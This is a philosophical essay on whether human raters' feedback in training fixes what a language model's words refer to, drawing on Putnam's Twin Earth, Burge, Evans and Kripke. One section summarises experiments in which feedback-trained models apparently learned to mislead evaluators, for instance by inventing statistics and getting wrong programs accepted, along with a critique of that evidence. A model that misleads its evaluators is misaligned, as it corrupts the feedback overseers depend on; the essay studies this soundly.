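But a state can also persist just because nothing removes it. Most people still have the small muscles that once turned our ancestors' ears, but their survival doesn't give them a function. InstructGPT's training penalized moving too far from the starting model and included passages of pretraining text. Both would tend to preserve existing states whatever the raters preferred. If a state survived only for these reasons, the raters didn't give it a new function.

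The studies by Liang and colleagues and *Honesty Is a Race* strengthen this worry. In both, information about the truth survived training even though the model's answers no longer reflected it. Its survival alone therefore doesn't show that training kept it because it helped the model answer accurately.

A defender of the selection account should look instead at how a state influences the model's answers. Training that rewarded pleasing claims removed much of the connection between what the shopping assistant registered and what it claimed. Feedback for accuracy might preserve or strengthen that connection. This would fit well with the selection account, which requires a system to use the information that a state carries.

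Researchers could test this by training three copies of a pretrained model with the same method and penalty. They would reward one copy for accuracy and another for pleasing answers, and give the third random ratings. They could then change the state that separates true from false in each copy and measure how much the answers change. If the state has more influence in the copy rewarded for accuracy, the ratings help explain why that copy uses it. If it has the same influence in all three, the ratings probably added nothing.

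The drop in made-up information from 41% to 21% with InstructGPT is some evidence that training strengthened a connection of this kind. But those figures come from tasks such as summarising, where the model had to stay faithful to a text in the prompt, and a summary can be perfectly faithful to a text that is entirely false.

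## The same text with different raters: can feedback alone settle what a word refers to?

Raters and the people who wrote the training text normally live in the same world and use words in much the same way, so it is hard to tell which group gives a model's words their reference. Using Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet with XYZ in place of H2O, we can imagine a model trained on text from one world with feedback from raters in the other.

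Putnam (1973) sets the story in about 1750 and gives Oscar, a typical speaker on Earth, a double who uses "water" for the other liquid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a real example. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", so a Briton and an American who can't tell the two salad greens apart may have the same beliefs about "chicory" and still refer to different plants.

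In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines beings that read and write but have no senses such as sight or touch. Even if two of them were physically identical, "water" would refer to H2O for the one on Earth and to XYZ for the one on Twin Earth. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why language models should be different, if they can refer at all. But each being gets its text and any feedback from the same planet, so the example can't separate their influence.

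### Four models with the same weights

Suppose Earth and Twin Earth both have computers but no chemistry, and their people have written exactly the same text. Developers pretrain some models on Earth's text and others on Twin Earth's, with the same random starting weights and the passages in the same order. Raters on one planet or the other then compare each model's answers. When asked what to give a thirsty dog, a model produces two answers, "Water" and "Sand". A rater on Earth and the rater's double on Twin Earth both prefer "Water", and they agree on every other comparison too.

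Combining two sources of text with two groups of raters gives four models. Training depends only on the text and the raters' choices, which are the same each time, so all four models end up with the same weights and differ only in their history. Suppose that XYZ contains no hydrogen, and that all four models say water contains hydrogen when nobody can yet check the answer. The answer is true if "water" refers to H2O and false if it refers to XYZ.

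| What settles reference | Earth text, Earth raters | Earth text, Twin Earth raters | Twin Earth text, Earth raters | Twin Earth text, Twin Earth raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of use | H2O | H2O | XYZ | XYZ |
| Selection by raters | H2O | XYZ, at least on subjects the raters judged | H2O, at least on subjects the raters judged | XYZ |
| Designers' intentions | H2O, if they meant local usage | Depends on whose usage they meant | Depends on whose usage they meant | XYZ, if they meant local usage |
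| Interpretation by present users | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |

The answer is clearest if a word's reference depends on its chain of use. Koch argues that words such as "water" and "gold" pass from speaker to speaker as names do, and that a model picks them up in pretraining. On this view, raters who only rank the model's answers do so too late to change what its words refer to. Similarly, if a crate of books from Earth landed on Twin Earth, where "water" refers to a different liquid, and librarians there put the most useful books on the front shelf, "water" in those books would still refer to H2O.

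*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that an appeal to history can make reference seem like no more than a chain from the model's output back to a human use and then to an object. This worry has some force in the mixed case. Raters on Twin Earth could spend years correcting what the model tells them about the liquid in their taps, and on the historical account "water" would still refer to a liquid none of them had ever seen.

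*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that Putnam also requires speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers. Even if a model could have this intention, the "other speakers" might be the writers or the raters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would put "nothing" in every cell of the table. They note that Twin Earth shows only that speakers can refer to water without knowing what it is, not that they can do so without intending to.

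On the selection account, H2O can meet one of the two conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière set for representing something while XYZ meets the other. This can happen in the mixed cases, such as when a model trained on Earth text is rated on Twin Earth. The model's states carry information about H2O, because people who drank H2O wrote the text, but the raters reward answers that are true of XYZ. If XYZ had been poisonous to dogs, they would have rejected "Water" whatever the text said. Their ratings therefore carry some information about XYZ, and the states they reinforce could come to represent it. On subjects the ratings never covered, such as the speed of sound in water, the model has only what people on Earth found out about H2O. The same word could then depend on states about two different liquids, and the account doesn't settle which one it refers to.

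One could also doubt that these ratings single out XYZ. The raters on Twin Earth can't tell it from H2O and would have approved of either for the dog. As with Dennett's "glug", perhaps there is no fact about whether the ratings pick out XYZ alone or any liquid that looks and tastes like it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a model that gets its weights by pure chance comes closest to a test of feedback alone. If raters on Twin Earth then gave it feedback, the model's "water" could come to refer to XYZ even though the model was never trained on text. Real models, however, are trained on a great deal of text before any rater sees their answers.

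An appeal to the designers' intentions works only if the designers intended something definite. They may have wanted the model to use words as they are used in its training text, or as its raters use them. If they just wanted ordinary English and had never heard of the other planet, their intention doesn't determine whether the model's word "water" refers to H2O or XYZ.

If present users settle what a word refers to, its history matters less. Putnam (1982), in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a stricter view, held by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that the right interpretation is the one that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. Suppose a reader on Twin Earth asks the model trained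 on Earth text how fast sound travels in water. The answer is also correct for XYZ, but only because the two liquids happen to behave alike, so it hardly gives the reader knowledge about XYZ. It would give the reader that knowledge if raters on Twin Earth had measured the speed and approved the answer. On this view, raters could affect what a word refers to by making the model a reliable source about their own planet.

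### How much feedback would change an inherited word?

What a person's words refer to can change without the person noticing. In Tyler Burge's "slow switching" thought experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. But he drinks XYZ every day and talks about it with the locals, and philosophers who accept Putnam's conclusion tend to think his word eventually refers to XYZ.

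A model trained on Earth text with Twin Earth raters is in a similar position to Oscar after the move. If the number of uses mattered, changing what its words refer to would take an enormous amount of feedback. Suppose one word in 5,000 is "water". A pretraining text of 100 billion words then contains it 20 million times, while the demonstrations that InstructGPT's raters and developers collected, about 550,000 tokens, would contain it about 110 times. Rankings add no uses by raters. The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the last stage would make the word's reference even harder to change. Even on Gareth Evans's theory, which ties a name to the dominant source of people's information, the Earth text would easily be the dominant source.

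The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* reports the philosopher Jane Heal's proposal that Oscar's word changes its reference when samples from Twin Earth replace those from Earth as the standard for what counts as water. In his first days on Twin Earth, Oscar would explain "water" with a mixture of examples, such as the liquid in this glass and the frozen stuff he skated on last winter. Heal's proposal is better than counting uses, because the word surely doesn't change its reference at the moment when his uses on Twin Earth outnumber his earlier ones.

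By this test, even millions of rankings might not settle what "water" refers to. A language model has no samples of its own, and a rater who prefers "Water" to "Sand" isn't offering a sample as the standard for the word. Developers could introduce samples by asking raters to check each answer against the liquid in a glass on their desk. A few hundred ratings of this kind might do more to change what the word refers to than any number of ordinary ones.

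Philosophers also disagree about what happens to Oscar's word. The new meaning might replace the old one, or the word might keep both, so that "water" refers to XYZ when he orders a drink and to H2O when he remembers his childhood. It might also come to cover both liquids, or there might be no fact about which it refers to. Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting Oscar by his present surroundings unless there is a reason not to, for instance that he has only just moved or means to report something that happened on Earth. If the model were interpreted the same way, "water" would refer to XYZ when it tells someone on Twin Earth how to cool a burn, and perhaps to H2O when it repeats an old report of a flood. That division is sensible, but it depends on where the model's users are and would work just as well without any raters.

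Real feedback could do more in the salad greens example. British raters who know their vegetables would reject an American description of chicory, so their choices would differ from those of American raters. After enough of these ratings, the model would describe chicory as British people do, and it would be natural to say that its word now refers to the British plant. However, the training text already contained both uses of the word, so the raters would have moved the model from one existing chain of use to another.

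### Names that nobody has used before

Language models can make up names that seem to refer to something even though nobody has used them before. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and it threatens their own view that a model's words get their meaning from human text. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. In a harder version of the task, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to those parts earlier,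 because they didn't exist.

Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could give a model's new names their reference. The creators of a very precise thermometer can intend its readings to refer to temperatures that no one has thought about, and a model's creators might have a similarly general intention. But one team could build a model to measure the probability of sentences while another built the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred. The intentions of whoever wrote the prompt don't seem essential either, since a random process could produce the same prompt.

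Readers' interpretations are a more promising source of meaning, but they may give meaning to too many things. Suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be an English word.

Lederman and Mahowald's own solution is that the model itself might have the intention. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of situations and is easy to use. We can't explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has this desire. But if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu teaches students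 and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor.

On this view, GPT-4 could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre without being conscious. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem provides some evidence that models have such intentions, but they also have some sympathy for the alternative that these new names don't refer to anything.

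Rater approval doesn't easily explain how a name invented by a model comes to refer. A rater who likes the answer about Marion Starlight has to work out that it describes Robespierre before judging its accuracy, so the approval comes too late to give the name its reference. Most invented names also never reach a rater. Lederman and Mahowald instead reject feedback as a solution because they expect that models trained without it could do the task well enough for their new names to have an equal claim to refer.

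The selection account suggests a better version of the idea, in which raters may favour a general ability to attach a new name to whatever the conversation has described and keep using it for that thing. This ability could have the function of linking names to their bearers, including names no rater had foreseen, just as a thermometer's function covers temperatures nobody had thought of. But pretraining already rewards the same ability. A novel may describe a character once and then use the character's name for 300 pages, and a model that loses track of who is who will predict the text badly. Feedback could strengthen the ability but probably isn't needed to create it.

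Ratings could directly settle what a new name refers to if developers showed raters a new product and asked them to choose its name. The raters would then be naming something, which they don't do when they compare ordinary answers.

### Words that rating guidelines define

Guidelines for raters can also specify how to apply a word that people already use. For example, they might count any answer that states a dose of medicine as "harmful". Raters would then choose "Ask your pharmacist" over "Take one ibuprofen tablet with food".

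This need not affect the model's use of the word "harmful", because neither answer contains it. The model might learn never to state a dose and still answer, correctly, that telling people the right dose isn't harmful. Feedback affects its use of the word more directly if raters judge answers that contain the word, for example when a user asks, "Is it harmful to tell people the right dose of ibuprofen?"

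Suppose the raters follow the guidelines and reward the answer "Yes, that is harmful." The model may have learned a new meaning for "harmful", or it may be misapplying the old one. An example from Burge helps to decide which. A patient who thinks that arthritis has spread to the thigh is mistaken, because "arthritis" refers to a disease of the joints. In a passage included in MIT Open Learning Library course material, Burge then imagines a community in which doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople also use the word for various other ailments. The same patient would be using the word correctly there, because it would have a different meaning.

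If community usage determines what a word refers to, the guidelines don't change what the model's word means. Its users take "harmful" in the ordinary English sense, so the answer is false and may mislead them. The meaning could change if the developers published their definition and users accepted it, as people accept special definitions in a contract. One way to tell whether the developers themselves use the word in its ordinary sense is to show them that stating correct doses prevents overdoses. If they revise the guidelines, they were trying to identify harm and got it wrong. If they reply that stating a dose counts as harmful regardless of its effects, they are using the word in a special sense.

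The selection account may lead to a different answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière count harmlessness among the standards that involve the world. But the raters in this example respond only to whether an answer states a dose, so training would favour a state that tracks stated doses. If a word gets its meaning from the state that produces it, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, "harmful" might now mean something like "against the guidelines", and the model's answer would be true. They could say that users misinterpret the answer, but it seems more natural to say that the model has told users something false.

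Ordinary usage fixes what "harmful" refers to less precisely than what "water" refers to. Koch's argument covers words that people can introduce by pointing to samples of a reasonably objective type, and harmful things probably do not all belong to one such type. People disagree about whether a crude joke is harmful. In such borderline cases, guidelines could make the word more precise for those who accept them, much as a community might decide that a very broad armchair counts as a sofa. Feedback could then teach the model where the new boundary lies, but the people who adopted the guidelines would have set it.

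## Raters who are mistaken: when error breaks the link and when it does not

A rater may have the right person in mind but believe something false about them, or may click the wrong button. A whole group of raters may share a misconception or confuse two things. All of these errors put false verdicts in the training data, but they don't all affect reference in the same way.

### A false belief about the right person

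Koch imagines a woman, Martha, who has lived with an isolated community in the South Pacific and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who says that he was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat this claim, ask whether it is true, or ask who Obama is. In each case she is talking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

This is a version of Kripke's argument from ignorance and error against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Martha knows almost nothing about Obama, and her one belief about him is false. If her description determined the reference of her word "Obama", the word would refer to nobody in particular, since billions of people were not born in the United States. Koch notes that some philosophers still defend versions of the view that use more sophisticated descriptions.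 For example, Martha might think of Obama as "the person this man calls Obama". That description picks him out, but only because the conspiracy theorist's word already refers to him.

Suppose Martha becomes a rater. A model gives two answers to the question "Where was Barack Obama born?", "Honolulu" and "Nairobi", and she chooses "Nairobi". Her choice is wrong because the name "Barack Obama", as she uses it, refers to Obama. If it referred to someone else who was born in Nairobi, she would be right. Her false belief therefore doesn't count against the first premise of the reply from feedback, that raters' words refer to things in the world.

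The second premise, that raters' judgements depend on what the words refer to, holds for Martha only on the weak reading. She understands the question, which is enough for that reading. The strong reading fails because the conspiracy theorist would have told her the same thing wherever Obama had been born. A model that learns from her rating may become less accurate about Obama, but if its word "Obama" already refers to him, its new answer is still a false statement about him, as hers was.

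### Random slips

Sometimes a rater knows the right answer and records the wrong one. Suppose that an attentive rater would prefer answer a to answer b with probability p, and that slips reverse a verdict with probability e, whichever answer the rater prefers. The probability that the record shows a preference for a is then:

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term covers raters who prefer a and record it correctly, and the second covers those who prefer b but record a by mistake. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.1, the result is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

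The same formula can be written as ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½), which shows that slips pull every preference towards one half. As long as e is below one half, the answer that attentive raters prefer still wins more often, and stronger preferences remain stronger than weaker ones. With e at 0.4, a preference of 0.8 shrinks to 0.56, so developers need many more ratings to detect it. With e at 0.5, every preference becomes 0.5 and the ratings contain no information.

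Real slip rates are probably well below that. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and even if slips caused all of their disagreement, a slip rate of about 16% would explain it. A reward model can also rank answers correctly despite some slips. In the example with e at 0.1, it would learn a score difference of about 1.05 instead of 1.39, but it would still score answer a higher.

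Slips like these don't affect reference on either of the main accounts. They don't change the chain of use through which the model got the name. On the selection account, raters still choose true answers more often than false ones, and the facts still explain why.

If e is above one half, the order reverses. Suppose someone has swapped the labels on the raters' buttons, so that 90% of verdicts come out backwards. A preference of 0.8 for "Canberra" becomes 0.26, and training pushes the model towards "Sydney". But to avoid the right capital for country after country, the model would still need information about which city is the capital. Training on mostly backwards ratings could therefore still favour states that carry this information.

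### A misconception that raters share

The formula assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions, but a shared misconception produces errors that all go the same way. For example, many people believe Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time.

Suppose developers collect 1,000 ratings, each comparing a true answer about Napoleon with a false one. In 900 of them, the rater chooses the true answer. In 60, the rater chooses the false one because of the misconception about his height, and in the other 40 the rater chooses at random. The model could match these ratings using a state that tracks the facts or one that tracks what raters believe.

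| What the state tracks | Matches among the 900 correct ratings | Matches among the 60 that reflect the misconception | Average matches among the 40 coin flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 900 | 0 | 20 | 920 |
| Raters' beliefs | 900 | 60 | 20 | 980 |

Training rewards a match with the ratings, so it favours the state that tracks beliefs. The coin flips reduce both states' match equally, however many there are, so the difference comes entirely from the misconception. If the 60 errors had instead been unrelated mistakes by individual raters, the model would have had no common pattern to learn, and the errors would have acted more like slips.

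After this training, the model produces the sentence "Napoleon was very short." If a name's reference depends on its chain of use, "Napoleon" here still refers to Napoleon, and the sentence is false because he wasn't very short. The model is then in the same position as Martha and the raters.

The selection account has more trouble, because the successful state followed the raters' beliefs even when those beliefs were false. That state therefore seems to represent what raters believe. But then the state is not in error when the model outputs "Napoleon was short", because raters do believe this. If the model's words also get their meaning from the states that produce them, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, the sentence would mean something like "people think Napoleon was short" and would be true, which is hard to accept.

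Raters' beliefs are mostly right, so the facts help to explain 900 of the 980 matches. This is not a sufficient defence, because the model gets the same reward for the 60 false answers as for the true ones, whereas a frog that snaps at dirt gets no food.

The defender has a better reply, which is that a state can track raters' beliefs without representing public opinion. People who think Napoleon was short usually have a concept of Napoleon and a false belief about him, not a special concept of what others believe about him. The model might likewise have one state that stands for Napoleon, which it also uses to answer questions about his battles and his exile, and a false association between that state and shortness. This would match 980 ratings just as well as a state that represents public opinion would.

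We can't determine from the ratings which arrangement a model has. Researchers could ask the model both what is true and what most people believe, and check whether the same internal states produce both answers. Until someone does this, the model's statement may be a false one about Napoleon on the selection account, whereas the chain of use guarantees that it is.

### Two things confused with each other

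Some errors can change what a name refers to. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans used "Madagascar" as an example of this against Kripke. According to the history Evans cites, a form of the name originally referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo applied it to the island after misunderstanding a report from sailors. He presumably intended to use the name as the sailors did, so he met Kripke's condition. The chain of use leads back to the mainland, but "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

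According to Evans, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. The source is the thing the information comes from, whether or not the information is true of it. Martha's error doesn't change the reference of "Obama" because the false information she heard comes from a rumour about Obama. "Madagascar" came to refer to the island because later speakers' information came mostly from people who had dealings with the island.

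Dominance is a matter of degree. Evans imagines that an impostor secretly took Napoleon's place late in his career. Most of what historians know would still come from the original man, so "Napoleon" would still refer to him, and they would have some false beliefs about him, such as that he fought at Waterloo. If the impostor had instead replaced him when he was an unknown young officer, before any of the famous victories, "Napoleon" would refer to the impostor.

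Raters could make either kind of mistake. Suppose some of them confuse Slovakia with Slovenia and reward the answer that Slovakia's capital is Ljubljana, which is the capital of Slovenia. The pretraining text contains an enormous amount of information that comes from Slovakia, so a few hundred bad ratings would only lead the model to say something false about Slovakia.

A rare name is more vulnerable to raters' mistakes. Suppose "Marlow End", the name of a village, appears only once in the training text, and raters confuse the village with its neighbour, Tanner's Cross. They keep approving answers that describe the church, mill and market of Tanner's Cross under the name "Marlow End". The ratings attach these descriptions to the wrong name, and soon almost everything the model associates with "Marlow End" comes from text about Tanner's Cross. By Evans's test, the name as the model uses it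 may now refer to Tanner's Cross.

The selection account could reach the same result. If the raters judge the answers by what they remember of Tanner's Cross, training favours states that carry information about that village. Oddly, the raters' mistake would give them more influence over reference, because if they had known which village was which, their ratings would have left the name referring to the same village as in the training text.

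However, the people of Marlow End still use the name for their own village, and a visitor who follows the model's directions to the mill will say the model was wrong. The name's reference therefore hasn't changed in the language the model shares with its users. The reference of "Madagascar" changed completely because everyone else adopted Marco Polo's mistake. Something similar could happen to "Marlow End" if maps and guidebooks copied the model, but the people who made and used them would then complete the change the raters had started.

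### Experiments on misled raters

Experiments suggest that many of raters' errors depend on how an answer is written. Developers could fix random slips by collecting more ratings, but these errors are not random.

In an early demonstration, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. They also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. A separate group scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

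Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether feedback training makes such errors more common. Their model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In one version, the reward model was trained on votes from a public site where people compare chatbots. Training with this reward model barely changed the language model's accuracy, but evaluators approved the language model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often. On questions the language model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 46.7% of its earlier answers and 70.2% of its later ones.

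In a second version, with a reward model built for the task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Because they were now wrong more than half the time, training on their verdicts would probably have pushed the model towards false answers. In a smaller test, ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the model's feedback training and 47.9% afterwards.

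These results are weaker evidence about ordinary feedback training than they first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the original study's code and reported serious flaws. The reward model never saw the passage, and the model in training saw a version so short that, in about 86 to 88% of cases, it didn't contain the information needed to answer. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Accuracy hardly rose above chance when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes.

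Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and did not rerun the human study. People did accept more of the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues showed them, but it is now doubtful whether a sensible training process would produce such answers.

The correction also matters for the strong reading of the second premise, which requires verdicts to depend on the facts. A reward model without access to the passage can only score arguments on whether they sound good, so its scores can't depend on what the passage says. When the reward model had access to the passage, the same general method made the language model's answers more accurate.

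For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied raters in a more realistic setting. They collected 12,652 votes from people who asked a question and compared two answers with links to web pages. In about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each linked page supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes, with a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley-Terry model. The association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations, at 0.273. With either coefficient, an answer one unit higher on the study's standardised scale has about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer, instead of 50%. The study is correlational, so something else about the answers with many citations may have attracted the votes.

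Researchers who judge answers to scientific questions seem harder to impress with citations alone. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of its comparisons, made by 102 researchers who could consult the cited sources. A standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a set of 169 comparisons, judges also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. The two platforms differ in many ways, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the raters' expertise and how much from their access to the sources.

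Explanations can also influence people who cannot check an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A model had answered half of them correctly. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, compared with 64.5% for people who also saw the model's reasoning and 66.0% for those who saw an explanation in favour of the answer.

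Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures for the model's reasoning are more encouraging. They imply that people who saw the reasoning accepted about 75% of the correct answers, compared with 60% for people who saw only the answers, while both groups accepted about 54% of the wrong ones. Each group had just 25 people, so either result could change in a larger study. When explanations argued both for and against an answer, 40.9% of the answers people accepted were wrong, the lowest share, compared with 47.3% when people saw only the answers.

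Raters may also fail to notice that a model is unreliable if nobody tells them when they are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later accepted the advice of a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this information, the figures were 38% and 48%.

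In one of the experiments, a model still persuaded 61% of participants on a question they had been unsure about, even though it had been wrong four times in a row and the correct answer had been revealed each time. These participants were taking advice for themselves, not rating answers for training, but a rater who compares answers on an unfamiliar subject and never learns which was right is in a similar position.

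None of these experiments suggests that misled people's words stop referring. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the trained model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The evaluator acquired a false belief about open-access publishing, as Martha did about Obama. The experiments are mainly about reliability, and they bear on reference only through the selection account, because they indicate what the ratings respond to. For example, if irrelevant citations win votes, training may favour a state that registers whether an answer has citations but carries no information about the cited studies.

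### Does content require accuracy?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can represent the world even if it sometimes makes things up. They also allow that a state can represent something even if it is usually wrong. For example, it makes sense for an animal to have a predator detector that gives many false alarms if missing a single predator could be fatal.

This is a good reply when the model makes the error, because its answer falls short of the raters' standard. It is harder to apply when the raters make the error, because their verdicts are the standard. If raters wrongly believe that Napoleon was short and reward answers that say so, a model that calls him short meets their standard.

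The reply covers random slips, since raters still prefer true answers more often. The comparison with predators doesn't extend to misconceptions that raters share. Real predators explain why animals have such sensitive detectors, so they also help explain the false alarms. But Napoleon's actual height does little to explain why raters reward the answer that he was short, and British caricatures of him probably explain more.

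Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the standard is truth, because the judges in their example are trying to reward truth. The judges' verdicts in that example always match their aim, but the training procedure receives only the verdicts. If the aim sets the standard even when the verdicts miss it, then the raters' intentions determine what counts as an error, much as the franchise-holder's intentions do for the coin detector. That view may be right, but it gives up the idea that a history of selection can set a standard without depending on anyone's purposes.

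They could keep that idea by limiting their claim. Raters who are wrong about Napoleon's height may be right about his battles, marriages and exile, and their ratings on those subjects depend on facts about him. Those ratings can give a state in the model the function of standing for Napoleon, and the model can then use that state to produce a false statement about his height. The reply then covers raters' errors about a thing as long as enough of their other ratings depend on facts about the same thing.

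Raters sometimes have only false beliefs to go on. Suppose a medieval saint really existed, but everything people now believe about her is legend. Raters reward the answer that she tamed a wolf over the answer that she tamed a bear, because the legend has a wolf in it. No fact about the woman herself explains any of their verdicts, so on the selection account these ratings can't give the model a state that represents her. Her name is still connected to her by a chain of use, as "Obama" is connected to Obama when Martha uses it, and the model could have picked up the name from the legends before any rater saw its answers.

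## Raters who rely on others, and models used as raters

According to the reply from feedback, raters can connect a model's words to the world because their own words already refer to things in it. But raters have only read or heard about much of what they judge. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam explains how their words can still refer to such things. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, and he would be wrong if he called a beech an elm.

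Putnam attributes this to a division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, fewer sell them, and fewer still can test whether a ring is gold. They all use "gold" for the same metal because those who can't test it rely on those who can. So what the word refers to depends on how the community cooperates rather than on what any one wearer knows. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. Some words, such as "chair", don't depend on experts in this way.

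### Judging an answer from reading alone

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question "What causes Chagas disease?" One answer is a parasite that insects spread, and the other is a virus. The rater has never met a patient or seen the parasite, but has read an article about the disease and correctly chooses the parasite. On Putnam's view, the rater's words "Chagas disease" refer to the disease because doctors can identify it. The same goes for a rater who has read that muons are heavier than electrons and rewards an answer containing that claim.

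This preserves the premise that raters' words refer, but if belonging to a language community is enough for a rater's word "muon" to refer, it may be enough for the model's too. Both learned the word from text, perhaps from the same article. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models' fairly ordinary use of language gives us some reason, though not a decisive one, to count them as part of our speech community. If the model's word already refers, the raters have no reference to add. If a word instead refers only for people who have encountered the thing itself, the rater's "muon" refers to nothing, and many ratings have no reference to pass on.

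A defender of the reply needs something that raters have and models lack, but that doesn't require raters to have encountered everything they refer to. Knowing roughly what kind of thing a word stands for doesn't meet this requirement. Perhaps nobody can refer to elms without being able to infer that an elm is a tree, but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that language models are good at learning such connections between words.

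Deference is a better candidate. If a botanist tells a rater that a tree is a beech, the rater will normally stop calling it an elm. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model can defer to anyone. This difference would explain why the rater's word refers and the model's doesn't, but not how a rating makes the model's word refer too, because the record of a comparison includes only which answer won, not whom the rater would trust about trees.

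The defender could also argue that people need to have experienced only some things, and can connect words like "muon" to those. Ratings of everyday answers, such as how to lift a box without hurting your back, might then connect a model's ordinary words to the world, and those words might connect the rest. This position is coherent, but it surprisingly implies that the most valuable raters for reference would be people judging everyday advice, while a physicist's ratings of answers about muons would matter mainly for accuracy.

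### Raters who check, and raters who are experts

Raters can also look things up or ask somebody. Coyne counts testimony, along with first-hand knowledge and expertise, among the credentials a person may need to give evidence on a factual matter. A rater who consults a medical reference work about Chagas disease comes closer to meeting the strong reading of the second premise, which requires verdicts to depend on the facts. If a virus caused the disease, the reference work would presumably list a virus as the cause, and the rater would choose the other answer.

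Checking a source doesn't give the rater's words their reference. "Chagas disease" referred to the disease before the rater opened the book, just as Putnam's "elm" refers to elms even if he never consults a botanist. The rater also usually finds more text, which the model may already have been trained on. Checking adds most when the source is newer than the model's training text, or when the rater knows which of two conflicting sources to trust.

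Developers also pay for expertise directly. Palazzolo, in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, reports that OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs to summarize laboratory methods for studying gene expression. Biologists who have used these methods know them first-hand, but a written summary is a demonstration, so the model learns from it as it learns from any other text.

Experts also rely on each other. According to Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, mathematicians on one platform write problems with answers, and other mathematicians must approve each one. The writer earns nothing if the model solves the problem quickly. This selects for problems that are hard for the model but that experts can settle. That is much closer to Coyne's evidence role than asking which answer sounds nicer.

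Agreement between raters is stronger evidence that they are right when they form their opinions independently. Suppose five raters judge the same comparison, each with a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. If all five instead follow the same article, which has a 70% chance of being right, the majority's chance stays at 70%, however many more raters follow it. Yet the developers would see perfect agreement among the raters who followed the article and a fair amount of disagreement among the independent ones.

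### Raters who ask a chatbot

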